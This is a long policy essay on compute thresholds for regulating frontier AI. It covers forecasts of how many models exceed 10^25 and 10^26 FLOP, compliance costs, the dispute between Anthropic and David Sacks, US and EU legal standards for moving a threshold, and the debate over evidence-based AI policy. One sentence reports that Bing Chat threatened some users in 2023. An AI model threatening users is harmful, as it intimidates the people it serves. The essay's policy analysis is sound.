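The early counts fit the forecasts. For the end of 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had taken the size of that year's largest model from the data. In April 2025 Epoch AI counted 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December, which is above the median forecast but inside the forecast interval. Only 2 models were above 10^26 in April, so that count had to rise by five in eight months to match its median forecast.

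A count from the end of 2026 would be a harder test, because the forecast number of models above 10^26 operations more than triples during that year. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations is a hint that the figure of 24 may be too high. The method assumes that developers keep putting nearly all their training compute into models close in size to the largest. If they have shifted much of it to experiments and synthetic data, there will be fewer very large runs than forecast.

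Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% interval. This gives the method only limited support, because they had set its main assumptions using data from those same years, and because in four of the twelve comparisons for fixed thresholds the method predicted no models and there were none.

The database leaves out obscure models, which introduces an error in the other direction. Smaller models are more often obscure than those near the frontier. By 2028 the largest run could be around 10^28 operations, a thousand times the European threshold, and many models just above 10^25 might go unnoticed. The figure of 165 is therefore more likely to be an undercount than the figure of 81. The published intervals don't account for this omission.

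The totals also do not equal the number of models a law would regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, and that it may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose. But companies that modify another company's model may have duties of their own, and the forecast leaves out these modified versions.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

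Kumar and Manning's alternative is a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is close enough to that of the largest training run so far. A regulator could look up the largest run every three months and, for the next three months, cover every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. The median forecast is that this rule would cover between 14 and 16 new models each year through 2028.

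The 165 is a running total, so the fair comparison is with the 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028. From 2025 through 2028, the relative threshold would cover roughly 60 models, while the fixed threshold would newly cover about 140.

The steadiness of the relative count follows from the assumptions. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest size and the full size, their average is about 39% of the largest. With the typical shares from steps 3 and 4, the number of models in that range is about

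0.90 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14.

Total compute doesn't appear in this formula, so the predicted number of models is the same however fast compute grows. The prediction depends heavily on the largest run's share of that compute, falling from 46 models at a 5% share to 5 models at 50%. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator planning for 15 models a year should expect some years with twice as many or half as many.

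A relative threshold suits a law meant to follow the frontier, and the steady workload is useful to an agency with a fixed budget. It suits a law meant to limit danger only if society's defences improve as fast as the frontier moves. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, and the largest run reaches 10^28 by the start of 2028. The relative threshold would then be 10^27. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 that year, of which about 17 would be exempt only because larger models had raised the threshold. Each of the 17 would probably be more capable than the original dangerous model, because training efficiency will have improved.

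A single company could also raise a threshold that is set relative to the largest training run. If the leading developer went from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, a rival's model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it had not become any safer. The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret.

Lawmakers can combine the two kinds of threshold, imposing light duties on models above a fixed amount of compute and heavy duties on models near the frontier. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter burdens for less risky models as one response to the growing number of covered models. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly advised California to pair compute thresholds with tiered requirements and exemptions.

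### A rising count and over-inclusion

A regulator will have more work as the number of covered models grows. With 48 new models in 2028, an agency that examined each one would start a new examination almost every week. Kumar and Manning warn that governments may not have the staff.

A forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 does not prove that the threshold is too low, because the additional models may be dangerous. If testers would find 120 of the 165 capable of serious cyberattacks, raising the threshold to cover fewer models would exempt the ones the law was written for. If they would find only 15 dangerous, the other 150 would be false alarms.

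The burden of 150 false alarms, meaning harmless models that the threshold covers, depends on what each one costs its developer. At $50,000 each, the total is $7.5 million, less than the price of many single training runs. At $2 million each, it is $300 million. Anyone who claims that a threshold covers too many models therefore needs to know what share of the added models are harmless and how much it costs to cover each one, in order to weigh the false alarms against the harm from dangerous models the threshold misses. Forecasts of model counts contain neither number.

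### What compliance costs

The duties in these laws vary widely in cost. The cheapest is a transparency report, which would cost a start-up $45,000 if its staff spent 300 hours on it at $150 an hour. Incident reports cost little unless there is an incident, but detecting incidents requires monitoring.

The cost of testing a model varies widely with the type of test. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $850 in model fees. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, which would cost $565,000 at $25 an hour, excluding the laboratory, supplies and scientists. California lets large developers choose their own assessments, so the cost of "full testing" there depends partly on which ones they choose. Independent audits and security against theft add annual costs, whether or not the developer releases a model.

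Multiplying the number of models by the cost of a report can give a total that is too low or too high. It leaves out the costs that fall on the company as a whole. It can also count the same work many times, since a developer with ten similar models can reuse most of its tests and text. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would require a new system card only when a model is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than the developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards, so a company could release several similar models and write one card.

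The cost of a false alarm includes only the work a company would not have done anyway. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. The law's additional cost for those companies is probably modest. Anthropic had a reason to understate the bill's cost, but the companies' published system cards support its claim. For a developer that has never written a system card, nearly the whole cost is additional, so an average taken from the leading companies would understate the cost to a newcomer.

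Some compliance spending may also bring no benefit. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticizes the requirement that large developers file quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and warns that the summaries may become a formality. A summary that repeats the last one takes little time to write, so this objection is more relevant to the law's benefits than to its cost.

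The opposite worry is that a law without a compute threshold would cost small companies more. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in Transformer, argued that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, and that a slowly rising threshold would limit the cost to a few rich companies. The article gave no figures, and most companies could afford automated tests at $850 a model.

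Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue, and the usual remedy is to exempt companies below a certain size. Suppose compliance costs any developer $2 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a start-up earning $40 million, but 0.4% for a company earning $500 million. It would be about 0.003% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, no covered company pays more than 0.4%.

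A revenue threshold exempts a rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that frontier rules should depend mainly on the company rather than the model, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or compute. The Reason Foundation describes such a bill in Michigan, which has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Under such a rule, forecasts of how many models will pass 10^25 FLOP would hardly matter.

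### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In 2026, an American dispute centred on costs to small companies. Anthropic's June framework, written mainly for the federal government, would cover developers of models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would publish system cards and half-yearly risk reports, bring in an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme.

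The investor David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, opposed the idea throughout. In October, after *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb.

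The size test in the June framework resolves most of that objection. The table applies that test and California's current law to five hypothetical companies. All the companies' revenue comes from AI, except the retailer's.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Duties in California | Duties under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $200 million | None | None |
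| Start-up with a larger model | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $300 million | Basic | None |
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Basic | All |
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $800 million | None | All |
| Retailer | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion, of which $10 million from AI | $300 million | Basic and heavier | None |

Neither start-up would have any duties under the framework, and the one with the larger model has more duties in California today. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds duties mainly for large companies whose models fall between the two thresholds.

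Sacks did write "eventually", which makes his claim more plausible, because the framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. A start-up that earns $60 million from AI and triples its revenue every year would pass $500 million in two years. But it would no longer be small, and it could spread a fixed cost over much more revenue. The bill would reach most of Silicon Valley only if most companies there earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research. The framework proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

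A more immediate concern is that the framework doesn't specify whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. If it must, a start-up that fine-tunes an open model such as Kimi K3, which probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to pre-train, would immediately exceed the compute threshold. Thousands of companies could exceed it this way, and only the size test would exempt them.

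The draft bill matters more than the framework because Congress would vote on a bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft therefore probably kept the framework's size test, though it could have dropped it. If the draft defines a covered developer by 10^25 FLOP alone, Sacks's complaint about start-ups is valid.

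Other features of the draft suggest that the burden would not be heavy. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it as too lenient. Evaluators could certify themselves, which a lawyer at LawAI expected to lead to cheap and undemanding audits, and the bill would displace state laws such as SB 53. If it did so and kept the size test, the start-up with the larger model would no longer have the basic duties it has in California. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws.

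In an August exchange with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, reported by Kahn, Sacks had also predicted that models would queue for testing and approval. The draft, as Hashim describes it, contains no approval step. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that this would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. A shortage of qualified evaluators could still cause delays, and the June framework states that a mature group of them doesn't exist yet.

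Neither side produced much evidence about the threshold itself. Sacks's hundredfold gap measures distance from the frontier, so it is relevant to a law about frontier models but does little to show that models near 10^25 are harmless. The figure also looks too large for many leading models, since McCandlish disclosed four days later that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were less than ten times above the proposed line. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's argument includes no compliance cost and doesn't mention the size test. His case would be much stronger if he named start-ups that the bill would cover and estimated what each would pay.

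Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue and training costs. The framework is consistent with that claim, but it gives no data for the figure of 10^25, which it attributes to Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the thousands of serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, including some in every major operating system and browser. Those discoveries show that one of the strongest models of 2026 was dangerous, but they don't show whether a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would be.

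The best public evidence of danger between the two thresholds comes from the British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3, in which the model completed a simulated attack on a company network. But Anthropic's framework would cover Moonshot, the model's developer, only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. This size test protects start-ups from the costs Sacks fears, but it would also exempt a dangerous model built by a small enough company.

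## What the law requires of those who move a threshold

Anthropic and Sacks were trying to persuade Congress when they argued over 10^25 FLOP, and they could do so with little evidence partly because Congress, like any American legislature, may choose a compute threshold on a guess. An agency that sets one by regulation has to explain its choice from a record of evidence. In Europe, a company that wants an exemption for a model above the line has to make its case to the regulator, and test results that would be more than enough for a legislature could be too little for that.

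### Legislatures

Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek (1949) gave American lawyers the terms "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" in the law review article *The Equal Protection of the Laws*. The US Constitution requires governments to treat like cases alike. Tussman and tenBroek asked how closely the people who have the trait a law singles out match the people involved in the problem it targets. They thought over-inclusive laws were harder to defend, because such laws burden people who have nothing to do with the problem.

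Courts are far more lenient than this analysis might suggest. If a law doesn't burden a fundamental right or single out a group such as a race, courts apply rational-basis review, which laws nearly always pass. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that challengers must negate every conceivable basis for the law, and that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The reason the government's lawyers offer in court doesn't have to be one the legislators had.

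The case concerned a 1984 law that required cable television systems to obtain a local franchise, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership and didn't use public rights-of-way. A company that ran a cable from a rooftop dish to the building next door therefore needed a franchise only if the two buildings had different owners. Four operators sued, and the appeals court saw no rational basis for the distinction. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that Congress might have thought common ownership was a good proxy for small systems, for which regulation would cost more than it was worth to consumers, and that nobody had to show this was true.

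Suppose California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and the developer of a harmless model trained with 3 × 10^25 sued. The state's lawyers could cite the tests of Kimi K3 or simply suggest that models of this size might help attackers. The developer would not win by proving that 46 of the 48 newly covered models were harmless, as in the invented example. In *Vance v. Bradley* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory retirement for American diplomats at 60, reasoning that the age limit was valid even if it was both over- and under-inclusive.

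Raising the threshold would carry even less legal risk, because the companies it released would have no complaint and members of the public have no general constitutional right to make a legislature regulate someone else. A developer still covered could claim unequal treatment, but it would face the same test as the cable operators. Courts also let legislatures address a problem one step at a time. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that more legislation may be needed for smaller models later, which is the sort of reasoning rational-basis review allows.

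A governor can ask for more evidence than the courts require. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and wrote that any California-only approach had to be based on evidence and science (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which is probably a better explanation for his signature than any new evidence for the figure.

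### When a court would want evidence

Courts require more justification when a law burdens free speech. The state AI laws work largely by making developers write and publish documents, and the First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

How much more depends on the document. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to a state interest and isn't unduly burdensome. SB 53's basic transparency report probably meets this test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the report contains the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

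A large developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is closer to an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because it thought the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject. A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by requiring the summary. The state could answer that a risk assessment is information about a product. It could also cite the same court's 2019 decision to let the city of Berkeley make phone shops tell customers about radiation guidelines. It is hard to predict which side would win.

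If the developer won that argument, the state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny by proving that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. That test is hard to meet, and California failed it in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state had banned the sale of violent video games to children, relying on studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression. The Supreme Court required proof that the games caused harm, and it held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence was not enough. The Court also faulted the law for leaving out other violent entertainment and for covering children whose parents didn't object.

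Evidence about a threshold's errors would then matter a great deal. In the invented example, 51 of the 60 models covered at 10^25 are harmless, and a developer would ask why the state hadn't let it prove that its model was one of them. A threshold of 10^26 leaves out 3 dangerous models, and a developer could argue that a state serious about danger would have covered them. Courts would still apply the lenient test to duties that don't involve speech, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. A legislature that expects a speech lawsuit would be wise to collect test results before it lowers a threshold, although equal-protection law doesn't require them.

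### Agencies

Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a regulation that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means the agency didn't reason properly from the evidence it had. The leading case on undoing a safety rule is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983).

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The department expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and most of these belts could be detached and left that way. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided that it could no longer count on much benefit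 and rescinded the whole requirement, and insurance companies sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the repeal by the same standard as the adoption of a rule. It rejected the carmakers' association's argument that the repeal should be reviewed as leniently as an agency's refusal to make a rule at all. It also rejected the appeals court's stricter approach, which demanded "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" for the repeal because of how Congress had reacted to earlier versions of the rule.

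NHTSA still lost. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags alone, since its doubts about detachable belts did not apply to airbags. Five of them also held that NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people may use it more than a belt they have to fasten on every trip. The majority accepted that agencies have to act under uncertainty, but held that NHTSA could not justify the repeal just by calling the benefits uncertain.

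The Court sent the decision back rather than restoring the passive restraint requirement itself. The Secretary of Transportation then adopted a new rule with a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. The original requirement was due to start five years earlier, in September 1981. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls about 180-fold in five years, so a compute threshold delayed that long would be badly out of date.

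*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) settled how much an agency has to prove when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated swear words on television and then decided to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court held that the FCC had to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but did not have to show that those reasons were better than the reasons for the old one. An agency owes a fuller explanation when the new policy relies on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have made serious plans based on the old policy.

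The Court also accepted that some evidence can't be obtained. An agency could reasonably be faulted for failing to collect evidence it could easily get, but nobody could run a controlled experiment in which some children heard swearing on television and others didn't. The Court went further in a later case about the FCC's limits on owning television stations. According to the law firm Severson's summary, the FCC had only fragmentary data on how an earlier loosening of the limits had affected stations owned by women and minorities. It had asked the public for more data and received none. The Court let the FCC make a reasonable prediction from the data it had, and did not require it to carry out its own study.

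None of these requirements applied when President Trump ended the federal compute threshold in January 2025. He revoked President Biden's order, which had set the threshold, and he needed no record to do so because a president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. The order had told the Department of Commerce to define which models had to report and to update that definition regularly, with 10^26 as the figure until it did so. If Commerce had issued the definition by regulation, a later repeal would have needed an explanation that could survive *State Farm*.

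### From 10^26 to 10^25 and back

Suppose Congress tells an agency to issue a regulation setting the amount of training compute above which developers need an audit. In 2027 the agency sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, after finding that no model below it can carry out a serious cyberattack. In 2029 the agency tests the 48 models between 10^25 and 10^26, finds that 2 can carry out such an attack, and proposes to lower the threshold to 10^25.

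The agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and explain why its 2027 finding no longer holds, which it can do by citing the new tests. It must also respond to serious objections and consider obvious alternatives. If both dangerous models used more than 4 × 10^25 operations, somebody will suggest setting the threshold there, and the agency will need a reason for setting it lower. A developer halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations may have planned on no audit, so the agency should at least consider a transition period.

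The agency doesn't have to prove that 10^25 is the best threshold, or that most of the newly covered models are dangerous. If it thinks missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as covering a harmless one, it has a good reason to accept covering 23 harmless models for each extra dangerous model it catches.

Whether the evidence is easy or impossible to get would probably matter more. Ten attempts per model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack would cost about $41,000 for all 48 models, at Opus prices. A court could fairly ask why an agency skipped such a test, but it could hardly expect a randomised laboratory trial of each model. The agency should also ask developers for their compute totals and test results when it proposes the change. If they don't answer, the FCC case suggests that the agency may go ahead with the evidence it has.

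If new leadership wants to return the threshold to 10^26 in 2031, the same standard of review will apply, and the result will depend mostly on the reason the agency gives.

| Reason for returning to 10^26 | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| A miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm | Enough, if the agency explains its view. The facts haven't changed |
| The 2 models passed only because the test was faulty | Enough, if the agency shows what was wrong with the test. This contradicts its 2029 finding, so it owes a fuller explanation |
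| Nobody can be sure how dangerous these models are | Probably not enough by itself |
| Audits cost developers between the lines too much | Not enough unless the agency explains why it didn't keep a cheaper duty for them |
| Voters elected a president who opposes the rule | A good reason to look again, but the agency still needs an explanation based on the record |

Relying on audit costs resembles NHTSA's mistake with the airbags. An objection to one part of a requirement doesn't justify dropping all of it when the agency could easily keep the rest.

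The agency could also leave the threshold at 10^26 while training becomes more efficient and models below it become more capable. Anyone may petition the agency to act, and courts can review a refusal, as the Supreme Court did in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) when the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases. But this review is very deferential, so an agency's failure to update a threshold is harder to challenge in court than a decision to move it.

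### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must study the threshold but can't change it. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which SB 53 created, the department must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It then advises the Legislature on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature can ignore the advice, and would have to pass a bill to change the definitions.

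The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards or federal rules for managing catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

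The last three are close to the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues used to compare kinds of threshold. These criteria mostly favour compute, though it is weaker on outside verification.

If the federal government adopts a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as the purposes of the state law allow, whereas it only has to consider the other factors on the list. No federal definition has existed since the federal order was revoked. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^25 and left the state laws in force, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure, whatever its own evidence showed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 doesn't have that force. Strictly, it is foreign law and not an international standard or a federal rule, though the committee analysis describes this factor as covering guidance from "other jurisdictions".

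The list doesn't include how many dangerous models the threshold misses or how many harmless ones it covers. The department could study those errors as part of its duty to assess recent evidence. But the section sets no standard of proof, so it doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a change or what the department should do when the evidence is inconclusive. In practice, the existing threshold would then stay in force until the Legislature replaces it.

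Lawyers and legislators also differ on which error they expect the review to correct. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats it as a guard against "scope creep", since more and more models will cross 10^26 as computing power grows, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that more efficient training would reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower it. The section's wording supports Orrick's reading, because it directs the department to keep "frontier model" matched to models at the frontier. The committee thought the department could also recommend definitions based on capabilities, so it could propose replacing compute altogether.

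Earlier proposals would have let officials change the law's coverage by regulation. Under *SB 1047*, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model each year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' objections and gave the department an advisory role instead.

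This changed both who could move the threshold and what evidence they needed. California's administrative procedure law normally requires an agency to show by substantial evidence that a new regulation is necessary, and that evidence can include facts, studies and expert opinion. The Attorney General would therefore have needed a record to support changing the threshold, while the Legislature does not. Opponents of the bill gained a slower process, since a bill has to pass both houses and reach the governor, but they gave up the chance to challenge weak evidence in court.

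*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. California's mechanism may be too slow to be useful. Suppose the department recommends a change at the end of 2026 and the Legislature passes it in September 2027. An ordinary California bill would then take effect in January 2028, about a year after the recommendation. At the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by almost two-thirds during that year.

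The way the California Department of Technology collected evidence for its first report also has weaknesses. It took comments through an online form and promised to review only those it received before 1 June 2026. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in six weeks later, and the tests of Kimi K3 came out the week after that. McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's training compute followed in December. The department can still consider all of this evidence, because its duty to assess recent evidence isn't limited to the comments.

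A bigger problem is that the form told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and warned that the department might publish responses with the sender's name. Developers that keep their compute totals secret therefore could not use the form to show the state which models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, even if they were willing to share the figures in confidence.

The first report had not appeared by early December 2026. The state's register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed only the due date when it was archived in August. The November recommendations on AI safety came from a different agency, in answer to Executive Order N-9-26. Newsom asked in that order about wider incident reporting, independent verifiers inside large developers' offices, outside checks of the documents that developers file,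 and a "kill switch" requirement, but not about the compute threshold.

Outside verifiers could still help with later reviews. California's governor has signed a law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and the executive order requires the state to publish their application criteria by May 2027. If the state let these organisations confirm compute totals without publishing the figures, the department would have much better evidence for its second report than for its first.

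### A company contesting its own coverage

A developer above 10^26 in California can't escape its duties by proving that its model is harmless. In the EU it can try. Erben and colleagues explain that Article 51 of the AI Act only presumes that a general-purpose model above the line matches the most advanced ones. Article 52 lets the provider contest its classification:

1. The provider notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
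2. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission decides. If it finds the arguments inadequate, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.
4. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The provider bears the burden of proof throughout, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, and the provider's duties continue while it waits.

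The best evidence for the company at the beginning of this account, which trained a poor model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, would be low scores on a wide range of benchmarks, shown next to the leading models' scores. The tests would need to have made a serious effort to bring out what the model could do. Promising strong safeguards would probably not help much, because reducing systemic risk is one of the duties that come with the classification and can hardly be a reason to avoid it.

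Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, before there is any model to test. This timing would make a developer's case harder to support, because it would have to argue from forecasts, for example by training smaller versions and extrapolating their scores. Such forecasts are fairly accurate for loss but much less accurate for particular skills. A developer that expected a strong model and got a weak one would not have its best evidence until long after the notification was due.

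There appears to be no public record of a provider using this procedure successfully, but that is weak evidence about how well it works. Providers had less reason to use it before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it accepts or rejects, so outsiders might learn of a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a model is missing from the list.

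The exemption procedure could also become overloaded. The Act treats exemptions as exceptional, but Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, while Erben and colleagues would aim to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. About thirty providers a year could then argue, with some justification, that their models were well behind the frontier. If the Commission accepted most of those arguments, that would be good evidence that the threshold was too low for a law about the most advanced models.

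The Commission could then raise the threshold for everyone. Article 51 lets it amend the threshold, a power that California's legislators took away from the Attorney General. The Commission must use this power when technological change, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes an amendment necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. An objection from either blocks the change.

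### Designating a model below the line

The Commission has to show that a model below 10^25 poses systemic risk. It can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. According to the California working group's summary, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

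The other invented company distilled a leading model into a small one with 10^24 operations, and the small model kept most of the original's skill at breaking into computer systems. The Commission could base a decision about that model on tests of it alone. It would need to show that other models of the same size were dangerous only if it wanted to lower the threshold for all of them. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decision, and the company could challenge those reasons in court.

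The Commission might still lose, because the Act requires it to show that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, not only that the model is dangerous. A small model that could break into a hospital's network but was otherwise a year behind the leading models might not meet that test, unless the Commission persuaded the court that the model's impact was equivalent. Wide use would help the Commission's case, so a dangerous model with few users would be among the hardest to designate.

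Once the Commission has designated a model, the burden shifts to the company. The company must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the leading models had become much more capable by then, the company could cite that as a new reason, even though its own model would be just as good at breaking into networks as before.

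## Whether raising and lowering a threshold should need different proof

American courts review an agency by the same standard whether it tightens a rule or loosens it, and they require very little justification from a legislature in either case. Lawmakers still have to decide how much evidence they want before they move a compute threshold. Some people would accept less evidence for lowering one than for raising it, because a missed catastrophe would do far more harm than unneeded paperwork. Others would demand more, because lowering a threshold puts legal duties on companies that had none. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence any AI law needs.

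### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

While Governor Newsom was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. He vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

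Newsom gave no evidence for either objection, and his objection about smaller models was a prediction. The tests of Kimi K3 two years later support that prediction only in part, because the model was still well behind the leading American ones. Newsom also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", so he was not asking for proof of past harm.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised such demands for evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court. A government that waits for evidence before requiring documentation may therefore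 be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to create.

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass a process rule, such as a duty to register a model or report on its risks, because that rule would produce the missing evidence.

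Casper and his co-authors criticized, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". But Casper's group also wants careful analysis before a government restricts deployment. In the 2025 report that Newsom requested in the month of his veto, Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, modelling and historical cases as evidence, along with observed harm, and recommend policies that generate more evidence. Both groups would therefore let a state require disclosure before anyone has proved that a model caused harm.

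In November 2026 Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence, but mostly about the models it covers. Moving the threshold therefore also changes what the state will learn.

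### Less proof for lowering

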